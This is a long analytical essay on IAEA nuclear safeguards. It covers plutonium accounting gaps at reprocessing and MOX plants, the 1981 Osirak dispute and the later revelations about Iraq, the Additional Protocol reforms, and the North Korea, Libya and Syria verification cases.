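Japan had the best-known cases. One began at a MOX fuel plant that opened at Tokai in 1988. Its operators soon noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. They worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States to build an instrument that measured this residue in place. Lyman puts its overall uncertainty at about 15 per cent. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached 69 kg, 15 per cent of which is about 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the instrument's measurements could not rule out that a significant quantity had gone somewhere else.

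The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the powder and analyse it. The operator refused. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington advocacy group that had published Miller's paper, made the discrepancy public. The IAEA replied that it had been measuring the residue in place every month and was discussing with Japan when to recover it. The operator then agreed to stop the plant, clean out the old gloveboxes and install new ones, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

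Nobody has shown that any plutonium left the plant. The discrepancy almost certainly came from powder in the equipment, and the monthly measurements gave the IAEA good reason to think so. But reducing the discrepancy took more than two years after it became public, and the goal is to detect a diversion of this material within one month. The IAEA had also failed to get the operator to open the gloveboxes before the discrepancy became public.

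Tokai also stored plutonium scrap, which press reports in the 1990s put at 100 to 150 kg. Much of it was impure, and the available instrument could measure it only to within 10 to 50 per cent, compared with an international standard of 4 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error on 150 kg gives an E of 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced that the operator would spend five years processing the scrap into a uniform material that a laboratory could analyse accurately.

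A third discrepancy built up at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which started operating in 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it was estimated to have received in spent fuel since then. This difference, about 25 significant quantities, depends on a calculation as well as on measurement. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly, so the reactor's operators estimate the amount, and the reprocessing plant first measures it after dissolving the fuel.

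A few months later, Japan gave a new account of the 206 kg:

| Japan's explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Stayed in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Lyman doubts these figures because plutonium in waste and cladding is very hard to measure, and Japan did not make clear how it arrived at such exact amounts. The explanations are still plausible, since all three processes do happen. He reports that 206 kg was nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed, so the total was about 7 tonnes. If the 1 per cent standard applied to that total, the typical error would be about 70 kg. The remaining 59 kg is less than that, but it is also seven significant quantities. After 25 years of operation, the accounts showed no sign of a diversion but could not rule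 one out.

Similar problems occurred at a French MOX plant at Cadarache, which Euratom inspected. In 2002 Euratom reported an "unacceptable amount" of unaccounted-for plutonium there. It took about two years to accept the operator's explanation that the discrepancy came from differences in measurement methods and badly described old material. The plant closed in 2004, and the operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium was still in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that two weeks of cleaning in 2009 recovered 22 kg, and that the total was projected to reach up to 39 kg. Finding more plutonium than expected eases concern about theft, but it also casts doubt on the accuracy of the operator's accounts.

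The most revealing case is the leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England. In 2001 its operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), and Euratom told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at Thorp. In February 2005 an audit of Sellafield showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. BNFL said this did not mean any material had left its plants, and called Thorp's statistical controls the most advanced in the world. In May the public learned that a pipe at Thorp had been leaking for about nine months. It had spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium.

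Accounting did help to find the leak. Several safety instruments were not working properly, and the first warning came in March from the safeguards department, which noticed that the plant was measuring less plutonium than the fuel should have contained. It took another month to confirm the leak. BNFL's own review said that the accounting system was designed to produce overall balances, not to track material promptly. Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff. He also criticises Euratom, which had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and apparently noticed nothing sooner.

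The location of the leak partly excuses the accountants. The broken pipe fed a tank where the plant first measures incoming plutonium. Near-real-time accounting balances material that the plant has already measured, so it would not have covered liquid lost before that point. The loss could show up only in a comparison with the reactors' estimates, which are less accurate. Even so, the leak involved 24 significant quantities, and the first warning took eight months even though the operator had every reason to want to know about a leak.

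### Rokkasho as built

Rokkasho was supposed to avoid these problems. Work on its safeguards began in the early 1990s, long before the plant was finished, and specialists from many countries took part. Instruments monitor the solutions as they move through the tanks. The IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money, but Lyman objects that sharing it creates a risk of tampering.

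The equipment has not made the goals achievable. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's Rokkasho project. In 2006 she acknowledged that even with an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, inspectors at the plant would be far from able to detect the loss of 8 kg. (By the formula above, 0.7 per cent gives an E of about 170 kg.) In 2009 she wrote that a 1 per cent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium was 80 kg, so the IAEA needed other measures for assurance, many of which inspectors could carry out during random, short-notice visits. Kuperman and colleagues report that these had not been introduced by 2014. They also cite a 6 per cent uncertainty for one of the systems that measure plutonium inside the plant. If such a system measured 100 kg, the error would be 6 kg, and E for that measurement alone would be about 20 kg.

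These results come from design and testing, because commercial operation has been repeatedly delayed. In 2014, the planned start was 2016. In August 2024, the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

The team that designed the safeguards said the most important factor in their success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman objects that safeguards exist mainly for states that might not cooperate, and that if the system at Rokkasho depends on Japan's goodwill, it would work less well in a state with something to hide. Lyman is right about the technical measures, many of which need the operator's help to install and maintain. But a refusal to cooperate is itself a warning that the Board can act on.

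### Is 8 kg too much?

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argues that inspectors should look for losses much smaller than 8 kg of plutonium. In his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, he calls the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and repeats an NRDC proposal to cut them to about one-eighth, or about 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

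He argues that the amount a state needs depends on its skill and the size of explosion it wants, and the NRDC estimates that a capable state could manage with far less than the IAEA assumes. The usual reply is that a significant quantity is an estimate of what a state needs for its first device, including losses, rather than a minimum. This explains why the figure is above the minimum, but not why it should be as high as 8 kg. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified the statement that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one device. That supports halving the plutonium value, but the case for lowering it to 1 kg depends on the NRDC's own estimates.

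The IAEA can't easily settle the matter because it has no weapons expertise of its own. Its figures come from advice that the nuclear-weapon states gave in the 1960s. In 1990 the director general, Hans Blix, asked those states whether the figures needed revision, but they didn't answer.

A lower significant quantity would affect sites very differently. In the store of 400 containers, inspectors would need 311 checks to detect the loss of 4 kg and 380 to detect the loss of 1 kg, instead of 211. Sites that now hold less than a significant quantity would need more frequent visits. The IAEA moved in this direction in 1993, when it raised inspections from one to four a year at some small sites in states whose small sites together held more than half a significant quantity. At Rokkasho, a lower value would not improve detection, because measurement error limits it. With one balance a year, E would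 still be 246 kg, so if the value were 1 kg, the IAEA would miss its goal by a factor of 246 instead of 31.

Cochran also criticises the time limits. The IAEA itself estimates that pure plutonium metal could be made into weapon parts in seven to ten days. He argues that even immediate detection would not leave enough time for the agency to report to its Board and for the Board to report to the Security Council. If he is right, better accounting could not solve the problem, and the only remedy would be to keep such material out of national hands, as the rejected plans of the 1940s proposed.

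### Are the detection goals pass marks?

Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the IAEA's own detection goals, and to consider them inadequate at a plant that can't meet those goals. The IAEA replies that the goals are only guidelines, and that it can still conclude from all its evidence that no material is missing when a plant falls short of one.

For many years the IAEA had a separate, easier accounting target for each plant, based on what the plant's instruments could achieve. According to Lovett in Physics and Society, the target for a large reprocessing plant was 250 kg of plutonium and reflected the measurement techniques of the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to tighten it, reasoning that this would penalise operators for measuring well. The IAEA then left the target out of its 1991 criteria. Lyman says this may have been an attempt to raise standards,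 but suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

Lovett, who had seen the agency from the inside, describes another weakness. Each year the agency judged its safeguards against inspection criteria that its own staff had revised to fit the budget. When the budget fell, the criteria became easier to meet. The agency could then report that safeguards were effective, so its Board saw little reason to increase the budget. Lovett supported reprocessing and believed that good safeguards for it were possible, so his criticism is harder to attribute to hostility to the industry.

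There is a reasonable defence of falling short, but it depends on which state is being inspected. A state that wanted a large arsenal would have to take hundreds of kilograms a year from a plant like Rokkasho, and even a yearly balance would probably reveal that. A state that wanted a single bomb would be less likely to be caught, but it would be risking its whole nuclear industry for a few kilograms, when it might do better to build a secret plant or leave the treaty. This argument is convincing for Japan, but the IAEA has to apply the same rules to all its members, and it could hardly tell a less trusted government that methods good enough for Japan were not good enough there.

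Lyman would accept more false alarms to get better detection. He argues that people have put up with false alarms at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that plutonium deserves at least as much caution. In a later paper, he, Kuperman and colleagues are more guarded. They point out that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who get too many may start to ignore them or switch the system off. A plant could tolerate several false alarms a year if each led only to a second measurement. But at Tokai, the second measurement meant cutting open the gloveboxes, and the operator refused until the dispute became public.

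## Would inspectors have caught Iraq before 1991?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq called it Tamuz-1. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) justified the attack by saying the reactor was designed to make atomic bombs for use against Israel. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970, and IAEA inspectors had found nothing missing when they last visited in January.

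The attack started an argument about safeguards as well as about Iraq. In resolution 487, the UN Security Council called the bombing a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime and asked Israel to accept safeguards on its own nuclear facilities. On 19 June, Roger Richter, an American engineer who had resigned from the IAEA inspectorate three days earlier, testified in Washington that the agency could not have caught Iraq making plutonium (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). In New York the same day, Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, said that inspectors would have seen it (UN Security Council, *2288th Meeting*, 1981).

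Richter had worked in the section that covered Iraq but, as Time pointed out, he had never inspected the reactor. This weakens his testimony less than it might seem, because the dispute was mostly about rules and plans. The reactor had not yet started, so nobody could have seen Iraq misuse it.

### Two routes to a bomb

Iraq could have taken the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 per cent. France had delivered about 12 kg of it, containing roughly 11 kg of U-235, which is less than half of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors counted and measured the fuel when it arrived, and Richter agreed that the agency could keep track of it. Gruemm, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that so little fuel could not have led to a nuclear explosive at all. His conclusion is only as certain as the 25 kg figure. If the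 threshold were 3 kg, as the American environmentalists proposed, Iraq would already have had enough for more than one bomb.

The dispute was mainly about plutonium. Iraq could have made targets out of natural uranium, placed them in and around the reactor's core so that neutrons turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and dissolved them to extract the plutonium. It had bought about 90 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. Italy had supplied "hot cells", which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, and a production line for fuel. None of this was under safeguards. A state had to report imports of yellowcake, but safeguards applied in full only after the yellowcake was purified. The Italian equipment was exempt as long as Iraq declared no nuclear material in it.

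The two sides did not differ much on how much plutonium the reactor could make. Richter said 17 to 24 kg a year, a figure that a professor at the University of Maryland had calculated for the IAEA. Under questioning, he conceded that Iraq would have needed extra pumps and cooling equipment to reach it, and that about one bomb a year was more likely. Eklund estimated up to about 8 kg, and Gruemm one or two significant quantities. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, thought 6 to 10 kg likely if Iraq ran the reactor only for plutonium, and about 1 kg if it did ordinary research.

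### What was in force and what was planned

According to Richter, IAEA inspectors came only three times a year and gave two or three weeks' notice. Iraq could have irradiated its targets between visits and removed them within days. The inspectors would then have counted the fuel, looked for the blue glow of a working core, and reported that everything was in order.

The hearing's appendix contains a written reply headed "IAEA comments". American officials probably wrote it, since it describes the agency from the outside and ends with a note that the IAEA had confirmed its account of the agency's plans and procedures. The reply and Gruemm's article both defend safeguards largely by describing what the agency planned to do later.

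| | In force in June 1981 | Expected once the reactor was running |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Two or three a year | Every two weeks once the site held a significant quantity of fresh fuel, perhaps fewer later |
| Cameras | None | Automatic, tamper-proof pairs |
| Yellowcake | Reported, but not under full safeguards | Under full safeguards once Iraq purified it |
| Italian hot cells | Outside safeguards | Under safeguards once Iraq put nuclear material in them |

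Iraq's agreement allowed the agency the usual maximum of 50 inspector-days a year at each reactor, including some unannounced visits. Richter was wrong to say that it limited the agency to three inspections a year. The agency chose to inspect less often than the agreement allowed because there was little fuel on the site and the reactor was not running.

More frequent visits would have made cheating much harder. At 8 kg a year, Iraq could have made about 2.7 kg of plutonium in the four months between inspections, so it would have had to clear the reactor three times to collect a significant quantity. With fortnightly visits, it would have had to clear it 26 times, getting about 0.3 kg each time. But the fortnightly visits were meant to protect fresh fuel. Gruemm expected that the agency might come less often once the fuel became highly radioactive, and would then rely on cameras between visits.

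Richter doubted that cameras would prove much, because operators of a research reactor constantly move experiments in and out, and a camera can't show whether a container holds a medical isotope or a uranium target. But he admitted that cameras might reveal far more traffic than Iraq's small research programme could explain. Gruemm calculated that the most productive arrangement would need 15 to 20 uranium elements inside the core and a blanket of them around it. Operators would have to move all of this material in front of a camera every few weeks or months.

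### Was Richter right about the inspectors?

He was largely right about advance notice. The right to arrive unannounced meant little when inspectors needed a visa. Iraq was also at war with Iran, and in November 1980 it told the agency that inspectors could not come for the time being. They came in January, travelling by bus through Jordan, and worked at night, in some rooms by flashlight because of the blackout. The war was a genuine reason for all this, but a state with something to hide could have given the same reason.

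Eklund told the Council that "ordinary visual inspection" would reveal a blanket of uranium around the core. That is true only if the blanket was still there when the inspectors arrived, so it doesn't answer Richter's point about advance notice. Herbert Kouts, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory who testified alongside Richter, estimated that the uranium targets might produce as much as a tenth of the reactor's heat. He thought inspectors would very likely notice the equipment needed to carry that heat away. This equipment would also have been harder to remove than the blanket. Richter replied that inspectors did not usually check a reactor's design in such detail.

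The agency's better argument concerned the fuel supply. Running the reactor to make plutonium would have used up several cores of enriched uranium a year, which Iraq could not make and France could have stopped sending. This check would have worked even if inspectors had missed every target, provided France was willing to act on what it knew.

Richter complained that inspectors lacked the authority to verify anything Iraq had not declared or to enter the hot cells. The reply calls it "conjecture" that Iraq would have failed to declare nuclear material in the cells, and points out that such a failure would have violated the NPT. But safeguards exist to catch violations, so pointing out that one would have been illegal does not answer Richter. Gruemm argues more convincingly that the hot cells were useless without plutonium, which Iraq could get only from Tamuz-1, so the agency could concentrate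 on watching the reactor. This approach is sound as long as the state has no other route to a bomb.

Iraq also influenced who inspected it through its right to reject individual inspectors. Since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected it, though it had recently accepted a Frenchman. Richter suggested that inspectors would think about how an adverse report might affect their own country's relations with Iraq. The reply calls collusion extremely unlikely, and nobody at the hearing offered evidence of it. Even so, the arrangement could hardly reassure Israel. The Soviet Union had once refused to trust Euratom to inspect West Germany for much the same reason, and its objection didn't depend on showing that Euratom's inspectors were dishonest.

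French technicians might have been a stronger safeguard than the inspectors, because they would have been at the reactor every day. After the bombing, France disclosed a secret agreement to keep its staff there until 1989. Kouts thought it would have been very hard to deceive them. Even if Iraq had kept them out of the Italian cells, they could have looked for heavy shielded casks and odd traces on the control-room recorders. But Senator Alan Cranston, who had brought Richter to the committee, said the French had gone home for more than six months during the war with Iran. Richter had never heard of the agreement while at the agency, and Senator Paul Sarbanes said that an agreement nobody knew about could not have reassured anyone.

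It is also uncertain whether the agency would have carried out its plans. Gruemm says that Iraq had indicated it would accept any approach that did not single out its reactor, but the senators had internal IAEA memos that were less encouraging. In March 1981 a group of agency specialists had concluded that guarding against secret plutonium production would mean searching for undeclared material, which they considered outside the scope of INFCIRC/153. They also doubted that some member states would accept the inspections required. Another memo, written four days before the bombing, warned that a state asked to negotiate on this basis "would laugh their heads off". Richter thought that its author was worried about countries such as Japan and West Germany, which had large research reactors. The American reply takes the memos as evidence that the agency was dealing with the problem. They are,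 but they also show that some of its officials expected to fail.

The reply concedes to Richter that the existing inspections would not have been enough to deal with secret plutonium production once the reactor was operating. Richter was therefore right about the safeguards of June 1981, although Iraq could not yet have misused Osirak because the reactor had not started. With frequent visits, cameras and control over the fuel, the agency would probably have made cheating at Osirak slow and risky. But Eklund was too confident in presenting this as settled, because the most important parts of the system did not yet exist.

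### What Iraq was hiding in 1991

Kouts told the senators that he would not have chosen Osirak for a secret programme, because buying enriched fuel attracts attention. He would have secretly built a reactor that ran on natural uranium. Richter answered that Iraq had first asked France for a graphite reactor, which is better for making plutonium, and that France had refused.

After the bombing, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The extent of this work became clear only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. Although Iraq obstructed them for years, they uncovered a large weapons programme at sites it had never declared. Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then largely abandoned because it consumed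 so much electricity. Iraq was building plants for this at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, north of Baghdad. It had done some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, close to the buildings that inspectors visited regularly.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a single bomb from its safeguarded fuel within months. It planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the French fuel and from the fuel of an older Soviet-supplied reactor. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995.

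These discoveries suggest Richter was right about Iraq's intentions, but they don't settle the argument over Osirak. Iraq changed its methods after the reactor was destroyed, so the events of the 1980s can't show whether cameras and frequent visits would have caught it making plutonium there. They did test Gruemm's assumption that inspectors could detect a country's weapons program by watching its one important reactor.

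The crash programme planned to divert safeguarded fuel, the part of the system that both sides had trusted. Inspectors could easily count fuel elements and would probably have noticed at their next visit that some were missing. But visits were months apart, and Iraq could have delayed or refused one. Infrequent visits had been reasonable when each stock of fuel was judged separately, because each held less than a significant quantity, but Iraq intended to combine them.

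The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman had made a related objection in 1981. Gruemm quotes him as saying that the safeguards mechanism was "good and reasonable as long as it is respected", but that a state could leave the treaty with three months' notice. Gruemm took the point seriously. He thought the main deterrent was what the Security Council would do after a detection, and he asked whether that response was as effective as the safeguards themselves.

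### A failure of safeguards, or of what governments had asked for?

Critics said that safeguards had failed in Iraq, and by the treaty's standard they were right. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but the IAEA had found no violation while Iraq was preparing to build a bomb. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq was the first case of non-compliance to come to light, and it shook confidence in the whole system.

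The agency had also encouraged people to expect more than it could deliver. Eklund told the Security Council that Iraq accepted safeguards on "all its nuclear activities" and that inspectors had applied them satisfactorily. The first statement was defensible as a description of Iraq's legal duty, and the second as a report on the declared sites. But a diplomat who heard both could easily conclude that the agency had checked the entire country.

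Defenders of the agency said, also correctly, that it lacked the information to look beyond declared sites and was not in the practice of doing so. According to the Belfer Center, the agency had believed that links to declared work would expose any secret programme, but Iraq's had no obvious links. Governments had encouraged the focus on declared sites. The committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 had refused to let the agency use all available information, and ten years later the American reply to Richter said it was "not reasonable" for inspectors to roam a country looking for undeclared facilities. American officials had once promised to pass on information about secret work when necessary, but American intelligence missed much of Iraq's programme too.

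The critics and the defenders can both be right, because the critics judged the system by the purpose of the treaty, while the defenders judged inspectors by the work governments had given them. An inspector could do that work well at Tuwaitha and still learn nothing about the building next door.

This defence has limits, because the agency could ask for a special inspection. The American reply cites that power as proof that the agency's rights were adequate. In the March 1981 memo, specialists treated a search for undeclared material as outside their job, even though the agreement required Iraq to put all such material under safeguards. Part of the problem was therefore how the agency interpreted its own authority, and governments supported a broader interpretation only after 1991.

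The IAEA would still have needed better information. Kouts had argued in 1981 that safeguards were valuable partly because they made a country's nuclear work visible, and he cited the suspicion of Iraq as evidence. According to the UN Security Council record, Israel's ambassador quoted an official or diplomat at the IAEA as saying that many people there thought Iraq probably intended to make nuclear weapons one day. They had good reason to be suspicious of the yellowcake and hot cells that Iraq was known to have bought. But the agency did not know about the enrichment plants Iraq built later, and it could not ask for a special inspection at Tarmiya without some reason to look there.

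## Did the reforms after 1991 close the gaps?

The reforms gave inspectors better evidence and, in most countries, wider rights to use it. They help much less when a state hides a site well or turns inspectors away.

After Iraq, the Board confirmed that the agency could look for undeclared material. At the end of 1993 its staff began a review called Programme 93+2. According to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, a memoir by the retired safeguards official Larrimore, the Board approved in 1995 the measures that existing agreements already allowed. The other measures needed new legal authority and went into the Additional Protocol of 1997.

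### What the new tools can find

Environmental sampling works because a plant that handles uranium or plutonium almost always releases some dust. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths. A laboratory then searches the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures which isotopes they contain. If a state says its plant has never enriched uranium above 5 per cent, a few particles at 20 per cent mean that its account is incomplete.

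Sampling can also date plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero each time someone separates plutonium. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

2^(t/14.3) − 1

This gives 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A laboratory can therefore tell whether an operator separated plutonium once or several times. But dust can also arrive on second-hand equipment, and inspectors can sample only where they have access.

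Commercial satellite images became sharp enough to be useful around 2000. Analysts can see foundations, cooling towers, new power lines, or steam from a reactor that is supposed to be idle. Large plants like Iraq's would stand out, but analysts can't see through a roof, and a small centrifuge plant fits inside an ordinary warehouse.

In 1992 the Board also adopted the rule that a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. This gives the agency time to plan its equipment during construction. It also means that an undeclared foundation in a satellite image can by itself be evidence of a violation, long before any uranium is on the site. However, a state that wants to hide a plant will not report it.

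The agency already had the power to request special inspections, and in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that it could use them to make sure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards. With samples and satellite images, the agency was now more likely to have a reason to request one.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
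|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, the making and export of key equipment, and ten-year plans |
| Access on a nuclear site | Strategic points, on routine visits | Any building, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there |
| Access elsewhere | By special inspection | Declared mines, workshops and laboratories, and any other place the agency names, to take samples |

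With a protocol in force, Iraq would have had to describe every building at Tuwaitha, including the one with the Italian hot cells, and inspectors on a routine visit could have asked to enter any of them the same day. The secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because the agency would have had to name the site before inspectors could take samples there.

The protocol also has limits. The agency may not use the extra access mechanically or systematically, and a state may cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter. If the state can't admit them to a place they have named for sampling, it must try to satisfy them another way, such as by letting them take samples at an adjacent location.

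South Korea shows how well the Additional Protocol can work. Young-Stewart (2017), in *How Effective Are IAEA Safeguards?*, counts the country among the agency's failures because inspectors had missed secret nuclear work there, which included enriching a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. But the government disclosed the work itself in 2004, while preparing its first declarations under a new Additional Protocol. Officials who must describe all their research, and who know that inspectors may visit the laboratory, have a strong reason to admit violations. South Korea risked little by doing so, though, because it was a friendly state and its violation was minor.

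### The broader conclusion

Larrimore recalls that states accepting the protocol expected the IAEA, in return, to state every year that they were in full compliance, and the agency set up a process to support such a statement. That statement became the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency compares the state's declarations with the results of its own inspections and samples, satellite images, trade data, and any other information it has, and follows up any inconsistencies.

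For both 2024 and 2025, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states. The 2024 total included Morocco for the first time. A state can also lose the conclusion, as Ukraine did during the war.

The reward is fewer inspections. Laura Rockwood, who headed the safeguards section of the IAEA's legal office, gives an example in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. If the agency is satisfied that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, it can inspect a power reactor once a year instead of four times. This saves a good deal of work, but if the secret plant does exist, the agency has cut back its inspections of the very fuel that would supply it.

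How much is the conclusion worth? Suppose that, before looking, one thinks there is a probability p that a state has a secret programme, and that the agency would find such a programme with probability q. If the agency finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With p at 10 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 5.3 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance of success, and to 1.1 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance. So finding nothing is evidence, and the harder the agency has looked, the stronger that evidence is. Nobody knows q, but the next three cases give some idea of it.

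### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The treaty allowed eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon that summer. The americium in them suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991, so it had probably produced more than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two places nearby that looked like hidden stores of reprocessing waste, which would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Hans Blix, the director general, asked to inspect both places, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

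In February 1993 Blix reported the discrepancy to the Board. According to Rockwood, the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent", the words in INFCIRC/153 that oblige a state to act without delay. In March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal and later froze its plutonium production in a deal with the United States. It expelled the inspectors when that deal collapsed in 2002, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

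Young-Stewart treats this as another failure to detect. The Belfer Center says that safeguards did not fail, because inspections had barely begun when the violation came to light. The Belfer Center has the better argument, since the agency found the discrepancy within months of its first visit, using a tool it had hardly used before. Governments then had thirteen years before the first test, far more warning than any of the agency's timeliness goals require. But the special inspection failed because no inspector got in, even though the agency had the right to enter and the Board backed it.

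### Libya, 2003

In December 2003 Libya announced it would give up a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had bought centrifuges and bomb drawings from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors had visited Libya's one declared research reactor for years without detecting the programme.

American and British officials had negotiated the announcement in secret. They then shared their intelligence with the IAEA, which confirmed what Libya had. Inspectors were useful for checking Libya's admission, which other governments could not have done as credibly by themselves.

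An Additional Protocol probably wouldn't have exposed the programme much sooner. Governments report exports of nuclear equipment under the protocol, but Khan's suppliers were private workshops and middlemen whose governments often didn't know what they were making. The protocol would have let inspectors take samples at a Libyan warehouse, but they would have needed a tip to know which warehouse to visit.

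### Syria, 2007 to 2026

Israel bombed a building near Deir al-Zor, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. American officials said the next year that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site.

Davenport (2026) writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that Syria refused the agency's first request for access in 2008, while the Belfer Center says that Syria allowed one visit and refused any more. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and collected particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the agency judged it "very likely" that the building had been a reactor, and it repeated that assessment in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011 and reported it to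 the Security Council, which took no action.

The agency never asked for a special inspection, though it had good grounds for one. The Belfer Center mentions the omission as part of a case in which the process worked badly. A likely reason is that the agency expected a refusal, as in North Korea, and saw no sign that governments would act on one. The Board found the state non-compliant without a special inspection. But each year the agency doesn't use this power, the power seems more extraordinary and becomes harder to use against the next state.

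Little changed until 2024. Shortly before he fell from power that December, President Bashar al-Assad let inspectors take samples at three places connected with the reactor, and the samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The new government promised unrestricted access, and on 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site.

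Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that 55 tonnes of it had already been made into fuel rods at a plant in Syria that the old government had also kept secret. The IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so Syria had hidden more than seven significant quantities. Davenport notes that American officials had told the press in August that the material was yellowcake. Inspectors at the site could see that it was reactor fuel, which is much stronger evidence of its intended use.

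Excavation at Deir al-Zor uncovered the reactor's buried cooling system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that one of the connected sites was meant for reprocessing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reports that on 9 September the Board unanimously ended the finding of non-compliance and asked Syria to allow further excavation.

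The reactor's purpose is still somewhat uncertain. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the reactor was of a type that could quickly make material for weapons, as Murphy (2026) reported on 7 September. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria, and suggested in Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* that the plutonium may have been intended for North Korea. Both may be right, because the reactor's design doesn't show who was going to use the plutonium. Syria had to declare the reactor in either case.

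The agency's 2011 assessment was correct, and it was based on samples, images and other governments' information, with almost no help from Syria. But the agency learned of the reactor only because of an air raid. Finding the fuel then took fifteen more years and a change of government, and until then the fuel lay without seals or cameras in a country at civil war.

The Stimson Center argues from these and similar cases that the Additional Protocol is the least that inspectors need. Its argument is strong for a country with many known nuclear sites, where much undeclared work might be happening next to declared work. The Syrian and Libyan cases support it less than the Stimson Center suggests. They don't show that the protocol fails, because neither state had one in force at the time, but in both cases the agency's main problem was that it did not know where to look.

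### Must a declaration be complete as well as correct?

Some governments say that the agency has no authority to look for undeclared sites in a state without an Additional Protocol. On their reading, a comprehensive agreement lets inspectors check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is. Inspectors would need the protocol to check that the declaration is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from it.

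Rockwood argues that the comprehensive agreement covers both reported and unreported material. INFCIRC/153 gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure" that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The committee that wrote it considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported.

Rockwood also relies on what the Board did before anyone had thought of the protocol. In September 1991 it asked the director general to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct. It reaffirmed the right to special inspections in February 1992, and that June it dealt with undeclared work in Romania, which the government had reported after the old regime fell. In the North Korean case it again demanded a check on completeness. The critics answer that these decisions concerned particular countries, or were only summaries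 by the chairman. Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board has used chairman's summaries even to deal with findings of non-compliance.

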